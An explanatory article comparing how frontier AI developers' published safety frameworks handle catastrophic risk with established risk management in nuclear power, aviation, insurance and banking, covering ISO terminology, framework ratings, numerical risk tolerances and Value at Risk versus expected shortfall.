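# Risk management in AI companies compared with finance and engineering

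## What risk management is and who practises it

Risk management is the work an organisation does to limit the likelihood and size of its possible losses. Banks, airlines, chemical plants and nuclear operators have practised it for decades and employ specialists to do it. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published their own policies for managing the catastrophic risks of those models. These policies borrow little from the older industries and often don't use their terminology.

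### Hazard, risk and safeguard

Most of the terminology comes from two documents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, published *Risk management* (ISO 31000) in 2018. ISO 31000 gives general guidelines for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the narrower *Safety aspects* (Guide 51) in 2014 for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 covers harm to people, property and the environment.

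ISO/IEC define a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as the steam inside a pressure cooker. A cook standing at the stove is in a hazardous situation, a lid that blows off is a hazardous event, and the burn is the harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often someone stands near the cooker, how often the lid fails, and whether the cook can get out of the way. A hazard that could cause terrible harm can therefore pose only a small risk if it is well contained.

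The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-1,000 annual chance of ten deaths and a one-in-100,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, but few people treat these two risks alike. The second is a tail risk, meaning a risk of rare and very large outcomes, and it is hard to learn about from experience. An operator could run for a century without the accident and still not know whether its annual probability was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

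A safeguard is anything that removes a hazard or lowers a risk. ISO/IEC put safeguards in a strict order of priority. Inherently safe design comes first (a cooker that works at a lower pressure), then guards and protective devices (a relief valve), and then information for the user (the manual). Design comes first because a safe design tends to stay safe, while valves fail, people defeat guards, and users can't be relied on to follow the manual. Some risk always remains after these measures, and this is called residual risk. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given setting, based on the values of their society at the time, and "safety" means that no risk exceeds that level. Because the public takes "safe" to mean free of all risk, ISO/IEC advise writers to avoid the word where they can, and to say "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

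### The cycle

Before looking at any hazards, an organisation sets the scope of the exercise and its risk criteria, which it will later use to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage planning and describes it as a key step because it determines which impacts count and what success would look like.

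Then the organisation identifies what could go wrong. For the cooker, the maker has to consider children as well as adults, every stage from installation to disposal, and predictable misuse, such as forcing the lid. Next it analyses each hazard by estimating probability and severity, and evaluates the result by comparing the estimate with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it by adding safeguards, then estimates again, since a safeguard against one risk can create another. It repeats this until the risk is tolerable. After that it monitors the risk, because, as ISO notes, a control may not always have the effect its designers assumed. The way people use a product can also change.

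The order matters because a company that chooses its criteria after seeing the risk estimate can choose criteria that the estimate already meets.

None of this is binding by itself. ISO describes ISO 31000 as good-practice guidance that can be used in audits but not for certification. ISO confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023, and a third edition is now at the committee-draft stage.

### Why banks and engineers built such controls

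Banks need risk controls because they lend mostly other people's money. A bank with $5 of its own capital for every $100 of loans loses all of that capital if the loans fall in value by 5%, and depositors who suspect this will try to withdraw their money before others do. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power needed risk controls because their failures can kill people, often people who had no say in taking the risk. They could not crash hundreds of airliners to measure a new design's accident rate, so they had to estimate it beforehand.

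A bank's risk controls mainly protect the bank, while a reactor's protect the public. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the two ISO documents differ in a similar way. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good, while Guide 51 defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The choice of definition changes what counts as dealing with a risk. A bank can reduce its own risk by selling a doubtful loan or insuring against default. A reactor operator who buys insurance passes on the cost of an accident, but the public faces the same danger from radiation. For that reason Ziosi and colleagues follow Guide 51 on frontier AI and exclude any "treatment" that merely transfers or accepts a risk.

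The distinction is not absolute, because bank failures spread and governments regulate banks partly to protect everyone else. But for catastrophic risks, a frontier AI developer is plainly more like the operator of a nuclear reactor than a bank. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, nearly all the victims will be people with no connection to the company. A developer can protect itself from lawsuits or faster rivals without making those people any safer.

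### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed later that year with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, thirteen more companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025 (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve published frameworks and six companies that had made the commitment but published nothing,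 including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither made the commitment nor published a framework.

The documents are fairly similar. A typical one lists two to four kinds of catastrophe, such as chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. For each kind, it describes a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make a model dangerous. The company commits to testing its models for that ability and to putting specified safeguards in place once a model has it. An officer or committee decides whether the model may go ahead.

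*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the frameworks with the international standards and found that the frameworks often don't state what "risk" means, why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. A capability threshold describes a hazard, but the frameworks usually don't estimate how likely that hazard is to cause harm or who would be exposed to it.

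Ziosi and colleagues also found that the companies' frameworks include measures that general standards rarely or never include, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and stress tests by third parties. Companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like, whereas ISO reviews a standard every five years. This helps companies keep up with a fast-moving field, but it also lets them weaken a commitment as quickly as they can strengthen it. Until recently, only concern for their reputation discouraged them from weakening commitments, though laws in the European Union and California now refer to these frameworks.

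### Measuring the gap

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has made the main attempt to measure how far the frameworks fall short of older practice. It first set a standard and then graded the frameworks against it.

The standard of comparison comes from Campos and colleagues, who criticised the companies' early policies for generally ignoring the risk management literature. They set out what a policy would look like if it drew on aviation and nuclear power, where engineers had already developed methods for tracing the paths to an accident. Their scheme starts from a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer can't measure that chance directly, so it translates the tolerance into levels for two things it can measure. One is a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of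 hacking tasks, which is a proxy for the danger. The other is a key control indicator, such as how often the safeguards stop misuse, which is a proxy for their strength. Once the risk indicator passes a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level. Fixing any two of the tolerance and the two levels determines the third. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development halts until they can.

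The scheme then depends on translating a model's performance on tasks into a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts to learn, for instance, which task a model would have to manage before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Experts can give an answer, but it is much less clear that the answer would be good, so the whole scheme is uncertain too. The rest of the proposal is more familiar from corporate life: a named owner for each risk, board oversight of management, and independent audit.

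Stelling and colleagues turned this scheme into 65 weighted criteria and scored all twelve published frameworks on each. A score of 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the criterion, 25% that it addresses it partially, 50% moderately, and 100% to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers finding risks, including unknown ones, and modelling how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers tolerances, indicators and thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and checks on whether they work, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who audits them.

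| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
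| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of all peers combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row shows what a hypothetical company would score if it copied the best thing any of the twelve had written on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best is 75% and the median is 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while analysis, where even the combined best is only 39%, may need methods that people are still developing. That seems right, because companies can already appoint risk officers, but they have no historical data for estimating the probability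 of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

These scores don't measure how safe a company is. The criteria describe an ideal, and Stelling and colleagues scored no bank, airline or reactor operator against them, so nobody knows what a well-run company in an older industry would get. They also scored what companies wrote rather than what they do, so a careful company with a terse policy scores lower than a careless one with a fluent policy. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (the usual public summary of a model's tests) after committing in its framework to share such results. The scores also don't measure whether a promise is any good, so a company could earn full credit for having a threshold that is too high to catch anything.

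The ratings also raise a question of independence, because SaferAI proposed the criteria, chose the weights, scored the frameworks, and helped G42, an Emirati company, write the one that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it. Other raters disagree about the order. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored the two almost equally.

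The scores are also older than those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which was published in July and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of seven experts graded nine companies, and for safety frameworks it used the same four headings as SaferAI. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The five companies that appear in both assessments rank in the same order, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the panellists chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how a grade was reached as they can with a SaferAI score.

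By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, as legal deadlines approached. But the Future of Life Institute reported that the first four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The panel wants Anthropic to reverse a retreat it made in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. SaferAI's 34% applies to the earlier version 2.2.

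## Risk tolerance: how much risk is acceptable

A risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation or a society will accept, stated as a probability and a severity, such as "at most a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people". The statement "we keep risks low" is not a risk tolerance, because nobody could show that a company had exceeded it.

A tolerance differs from a limit, which is a measured ceiling on exposure or operation that triggers a set response when breached. Reactor operators can measure the coolant's temperature and shut the reactor down when it passes a limit, but no instrument measures the chance of a meltdown, so they choose limits that should keep that chance within the tolerance. A tolerance also differs from a capability threshold, which doesn't include a probability of harm. Two companies could adopt the same capability threshold and safeguards,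 and one could still be accepting ten times as much risk because ten times as many would-be attackers use its model.

Terms for risk tolerance vary between fields. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call a tolerance a "risk threshold" and note that companies dealing with business risks sometimes call it their "risk appetite".

### Nuclear power

American regulators licensed reactors for years without saying how much risk they were accepting. They required designs that could cope with certain assumed severe accidents, and judged whether the plant posed an "undue risk". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody had a method for estimating the overall risk of an ordinary American reactor until 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island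 in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy, and the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986.

The NRC's goals are that people should bear "no significant additional risk" from a nuclear plant, and that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of making electricity, or safer. In numerical terms, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person living within a mile of the plant already faces. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

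These objectives are awkward to apply to a single plant, so the NRC uses two simpler benchmarks instead. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, in which radioactivity escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000. If a plant is above either benchmark, the NRC expects any change its operator proposes to lower that risk or leave it unchanged. The 1986 policy also contained a guideline of one in a million for any "large release". The staff gave up trying to define the term usefully in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve.

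An operator gets a licence by complying with the NRC's detailed rules, and the NRC uses the American numbers to judge whether those rules are strict enough. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain for the numbers to serve as licensing requirements, and it later told its staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four regulated industries, therefore overstates the numbers' legal force when it says that operators must demonstrate that they meet them.

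The goals also omit some risks. The NRC left sabotage out of the 1983 version because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. It also has no goal for land contamination, although its staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that this can be a major part of the damage. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the staff gave the Commission the option of exploring a policy on property damage, but the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead.

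### Aircraft, insurers and banks

The best-known risk limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave this in 1988 as the maximum probability of failure conditions that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one in a billion. Doubling the number of these conditions without tightening the limit for each would double the risk to passengers.

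The FAA replaced its 1988 circular with *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The new circular is guidance, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show they comply with the law. It exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probability analysis because evacuations have too many possible causes to calculate the odds. For this equipment, the FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

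Financial tolerances are much looser. Article 101 of Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to cover its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5% (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority). The law thus allows a one-in-200 chance each year that an insurer's losses exceed its capital. The same chance of a crash would be unacceptable for an aircraft, but an insolvent insurer mostly costs people money, and regulators can often transfer its policies to another company.

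Banks set their own risk tolerance in addition to meeting the regulatory minimum. The board approves a risk appetite statement, which sets out how much the bank is prepared to lose in pursuit of profit, and managers turn it into limits for each business line. For example, a board might decide that the bank should stay above its minimum capital even in a recession as bad as 2008's. Directors can reasonably make this choice for shareholders, who bear the first losses and collect the profits. Directors have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk of death strangers should bear, so governments usually make that decision for hazardous industries.

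### Britain's three bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, explained its numerical risk limits more fully than most regulators. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out three bands. HSE regards a yearly risk of death from an activity as unacceptable if it is above one in 1,000 for workers or one in 10,000 for members of the public, whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Below one in a million for either group, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable".

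An operator required to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) has to ask what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. It can reject a measure as too expensive only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, showed inspectors of chemical sites how to quantify this test. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested maximum of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit. Suppose a new valve would prevent 0.1 expected deaths over its life, a benefit worth £165,000. An operator whose risks were near the ceiling might have to spend up to £1.65 million on the valve, while one whose risks were already close to broadly acceptable could refuse if the price was much above £165,000.

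Because of this duty, actual risks are usually far below the ceiling. In the late 1990s, a member of the public in Britain had about a one in 1.5 million chance of dying in a gas accident each year. HSE remarked that its upper limits "rarely bite". Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, still treats the tolerability scheme as central to its decisions.

The United States may be moving the other way. On 1 July 2026 the NRC published a proposal to overhaul its radiation rules. It would drop the requirement to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", which is similar to the British duty. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. The Washington Examiner quoted the NRC's chair in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'*, and he denied that this lowered the standard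 for safety. But if a regulator keeps a ceiling and removes the duty to go below it, operators lose a reason to reduce risks already under it.

### From one person's risk to a whole population's

A tolerance for one person's risk implies a tolerance for accidents. Suppose that an accident would kill a tenth of the people exposed to it, and that nobody's yearly risk of death may exceed one in a million. A person dies only if the accident happens and they are among the unlucky tenth, so:

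yearly chance of the accident × 1/10 ≤ 1/1,000,000

The accident may therefore have a yearly chance of at most one in 100,000.

This calculation leaves out the number of people exposed. If 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, the accident kills 100 of them, and the expected toll is 0.001 deaths a year. If the accident exposes 300 million people, it kills 30 million, and the expected toll is 300 deaths a year. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, but very few people would consider the two accidents equally tolerable. The NRC's health objectives have the same weakness because they concern the risk to an average neighbour, regardless of how many neighbours there are.

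Some regulators therefore add a second test, the F-N curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. HSE proposed one point on such a curve, at which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the industrial complex at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE inspectors later extended the point into a line on which the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the death toll, so the limit for accidents that kill 500 or more people is one in 50,000 a year.

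On that line, the yearly chance of an accident that killed 30 million people could be at most about one in three billion. The conversion above permitted one in 100,000, which is 30,000 times higher. HSE warned that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, so one in three billion isn't an actual standard. Still, a regulator who limited each person's risk to the usual level could permit a national catastrophe far more often than the F-N line allows.

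Experts disagree about whether to treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total death toll. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a "risk aversion coefficient" of 1.2 for early deaths. If this is an exponent, which is the usual form, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 4,000 accidents that each kill one person. The NRC left this weighting out of its 1986 objectives, and HSE's chemical inspectors came to prefer unweighted expected deaths after research questioned such weightings. Yet HSE also held that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept however unlikely they are, a judgement that no curve can express.

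### What AI developers state instead

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". The wording allowed them to define these thresholds by what a model can do instead of how much risk it poses, and they have largely done so.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, comes close to stating a tolerance. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. The death toll is nearly the same as in HSE's criterion for industrial sites, but OpenAI does not attach a frequency to it, as HSE did. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", after allowing for "appropriate safety margins", but does not specify either.

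OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it gives no maximum probability to compare those estimates with. Instead, it uses tiers of capability. A model in the second tier for weapons, for instance, can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI has treated models as having reached a tier when it couldn't rule this out. This caution reduces the chance of underestimating a model's capabilities, but it doesn't show how much risk OpenAI accepts once safeguards are in place.

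Other developers have been no clearer. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies in their study below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, often because the companies relied on unmeasurable terms like "severe". *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) found that none of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stated an acceptable level of residual risk.

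A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it states that level. Stelling and colleagues argue that if the company doesn't state it, outsiders have to guess it from the safeguards and can't easily tell when the company starts accepting more risk. Several companies also judge their risk relative to their competitors' models, so the level they accept can rise whenever a competitor becomes less careful.

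Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. AI developers mostly set the limit themselves, as well as showing that they stay within it.

### Proposals for numerical thresholds

Koessler and colleagues suggest what a numerical risk tolerance for AI could look like. For example, a company or regulator might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

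A developer could apply this number directly, by estimating a model's risk before release and comparing the two. It could also use the number indirectly, as Campos and colleagues propose, to work out what level of capability would make the risk too high and what safeguards would bring it back down. It would then only have to test for the capability. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect use, and only as one consideration among several, because they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision.

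An example with invented numbers illustrates the indirect method. Suppose that ten groups a year try to release a pathogen that would kill at least 50 people, and that each has a 1% chance of success without AI. A regulator applies HSE's figure and lets a model add at most a one-in-5,000 yearly chance of such an attack. Each group's chance could then rise by only 0.002 percentage points, to 1.002%. No test of a model could detect such a small difference. If the model without safeguards would double each group's chance to 2%, the safeguards would have to remove 99.8% of the increase.

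The developer might well conclude that it can't meet this tolerance. It could withhold the model, or argue openly that the benefits of AI justify more risk than Britain accepts from a chemical plant. That argument might be right, since a model that speeds up medical research could save many lives. Koessler and colleagues list the choices someone has to make before picking a number: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They encourage companies to start experimenting with numbers but consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

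One objection is that these numbers would be falsely precise. Nobody knows how many groups would attempt an attack or how much a model would help them, so a claim that the risk is below one in 5,000 would look scientific but rest on guesses. Using such numbers would also tempt companies to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues concede. Practice in the older industries gives this objection some support. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it couldn't measure the risk, and much of the harm people fear from AI is also deliberate. When the FAA couldn't calculate the odds of an evacuation, it prescribed equipment instead.

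Collman and colleagues reply that sound engineering requires people to put a number on their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and to revise it as they learn more. If developers understand the risk poorly, their estimate should have a wide range that readers can see. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and believe that anyone who built superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster. They expect that honest estimates would make the companies look reckless, which they consider a reason to demand them. But their argument about uncertainty doesn't depend on their view of superintelligence, because a developer that refuses to give a number still has to guess that the risk is low enough whenever it releases a model.

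It helps to set a risk tolerance separately from estimating the risk. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to accept, so people can make it before they have the evidence or methods that an estimate needs. In 1967, the British nuclear official F. R. Farmer proposed a criterion based on the frequency and size of accidents, eight years before the first full method for estimating the risk of American reactors. When the NRC proposed its own numbers in 1982, it said they should aid professional judgment, not replace it. The objection that numerical limits suggest false precision is a good reason not to let a developer pass its own model because its own estimate fell just below the limit, but a poor reason to keep the limit secret or not set one.

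## Tail-risk measures in finance: Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Once a bank has decided how much risk to accept, it has to estimate how much it is taking, and for trading positions it uses two measures. Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that the bank has a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding over a set period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. The European rule that an insurer must have enough capital for 199 years out of 200 uses a 99.5% VaR over one year. Banks usually calculate VaR over one or ten days.

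### What each measure leaves out

Let L be the loss over the period and α the confidence level, such as 0.99. Then:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, from u = α to u = 1

The second formula averages the VaRs at every confidence level above α, which gives the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases.

Suppose portfolio A loses $10 million in 5% of years and nothing otherwise. Portfolio B loses $10 million in 4.5% of years and $1 billion in 0.5%.

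| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $0.5 million | $5.45 million |
| 99% VaR | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99.6% VaR | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 99% expected shortfall | $10 million | $505 million |

Both portfolios lose $10 million or less in at least 99% of years, so they have the same 99% VaR. But B loses $1 billion in half of its worst 1% of years, and its average loss over that 1% is $505 million. If the rare loss were $1 trillion, B's 99% VaR would still be $10 million. A trader whose bosses watch only VaR can therefore collect steady fees for insuring other people against a crash while barely changing the reported VaR.

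VaR can also understate a bank's risk when its desks' figures are added together. Suppose two desks each hold a $100 million loan with a 0.7% chance of total loss, and the loans are independent. Each desk reports a 99% VaR of zero, because 0.7% is less than 1%. But the chance that at least one loan fails is 1.4%, so the VaR for the pair is $100 million. Expected shortfall doesn't have this defect, because the desks' figures never add up to less than the bank's. In this example, it is $70 million for each loan and about $100 million for the pair.

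The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its *Calculation of RWA for market risk* defines expected shortfall slightly differently, as the average of losses exceeding the VaR. The two definitions give the same result when losses vary smoothly. For portfolio B, the Basel definition would give $1 billion, but for portfolio A it would give no value, since no loss there exceeds $10 million.

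### How banks estimate them

The simplest method is historical simulation. The bank takes today's positions and calculates what they would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, then sorts the results. The 99% VaR is the sixth-worst loss, because only five of the 500 days, or 1%, were worse. The expected shortfall is the average of those five losses.

A parametric model assumes a shape for the distribution of losses, often the normal bell curve, and estimates its width from the data. With a normal distribution centred on zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, so a portfolio whose daily results have a standard deviation of $1 million has a one-day VaR of $2.33 million. The calculation is quick, but extreme moves in market prices are much more common than a bell curve implies.

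In a Monte Carlo simulation, the bank draws thousands of random combinations of price movements from a model of the market and revalues its positions under each. This works well for options, whose value can change abruptly. It produces many data points, but they can't contain anything the model omits. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* lets supervisors approve either kind of simulation or another suitable method.

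All three methods rely on past data at some point, and very little of that data comes from the tail. The expected shortfall in the 500-day example is calculated from five days of losses.

### Backtesting

Banks can check VaR by comparing it with their actual losses, which is called backtesting. A 99% one-day VaR is a loss that the bank forecasts it will exceed on one day in 100. By the evening, the bank knows whether that day's loss exceeded the VaR. A day when it does is called an exception.

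The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires banks to count exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. A bank makes one count from its actual results and another from the results it would have had with the previous day's positions unchanged, then uses the higher count. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by leaving out data. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. In the table below, the multiplier scales up the bank's capital requirement, and the last column is calculated from the binomial distribution.

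| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model lands here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% |
| Yellow (now "amber") | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% |

In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier and may forbid the bank to use the model. Each trading desk also has its own test and must switch to a standard formula after more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

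The test has little power to catch a moderately bad model. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone. The test also counts exceptions without regard to their size. For portfolio B, there is a 95% chance that ten years of annual backtests would not include the billion-dollar loss.

Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR. A VaR backtest counts exceptions, the days when losses exceed the VaR, but expected shortfall is an average loss over rare days, so it takes a long time to check. That is why the Basel rules still use VaR for backtesting even where they use expected shortfall to set capital.

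### August 2007 and the 2008 crisis

A model fitted to data from a calm period underestimates the losses in a turbulent one. In 2006, the daily movements of the S&P 500 share index had a standard deviation of about 0.6%, which gives a 99% one-day VaR of about 1.5% under a normal distribution. On 15 October 2008, the index fell by 9%. A bank that used only the latest year of data would have raised its estimate by then, but only after many of the losses had occurred. Before the crisis, the low estimates let banks take larger positions without breaching their VaR limits.

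The failures began earlier, in August 2007. Hedge funds that chose shares by computer started losing heavily on 7 and 8 August, even though the overall stock market was up on both days. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row. Under a normal distribution, such a day should occur about once in 10^135 years, so the model was wrong.

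Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT later reconstructed the episode by simulating a typical strategy of this kind. They suggested that one or more large funds had sold their holdings quickly, which pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and forced those funds to sell too. Past prices contained little warning, because the danger came from how many funds now held the same shares. A longer data window would have helped only if it had included a similar rush to sell.

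The Swiss bank UBS explained in an April 2008 report to shareholders that it had bought the safest-rated slices of American mortgage securities and insured many of them against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Price movements from a calm period suggested that this was enough. UBS's risk systems therefore treated the insured positions as fully hedged, so these positions added nothing to its VaR. UBS lost about $18.7 billion on the American mortgage market in 2007, much of it on these slices. Backtesting revealed a problem only once the losses were arriving, with well over ten exceptions in both 2007 and 2008.

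### Basel's move to expected shortfall

The Basel Committee cites the trading losses of 2008 as the reason for its reforms. In July 2009 it introduced Basel 2.5 as a stopgap to raise capital requirements. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) then proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change so that capital would reflect tail risk and remain adequate in periods of market stress.

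It also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. A bank with normally distributed losses would need about the same capital as before, because its 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and its 99% VaR is 2.33. A bank whose losses have a fatter tail would need more. The increase is about 11% for Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of fat-tailed returns. For portfolio B, the 97.5% expected shortfall is $208 million, over 20 times its 99% VaR.

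An 11% increase would not have saved many banks in 2008. Two accompanying changes probably matter more for ordinary portfolios, and both address the reliance on data from calm periods.

The first is that the bank must calibrate its estimate to a period of stress. It searches a history that goes back at least to 2007 for the 12 months that would have hurt its current portfolio most. Some of today's risk factors (the prices and rates that drive the portfolio's value) have no data that old, so the bank uses a reduced set that does:

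ES = ES(reduced set, stressed year) × ES(full set, past year) / ES(reduced set, past year)

Suppose the reduced set gives $60 million for the stressed year and $16 million for the past year, and the full set gives $20 million for the past year. The estimate is $60 million × 20/16, or $75 million, compared with $20 million if the bank had looked only at the past year.

The new rules also change the time a bank is assumed to need to exit its positions, which used to be ten days for everything. They keep ten days for the share prices of large companies but use 60 for risky corporate bonds and 120 for some complex credit positions. If all of a portfolio's risk has a 60-day horizon, the formula multiplies its ten-day expected shortfall by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

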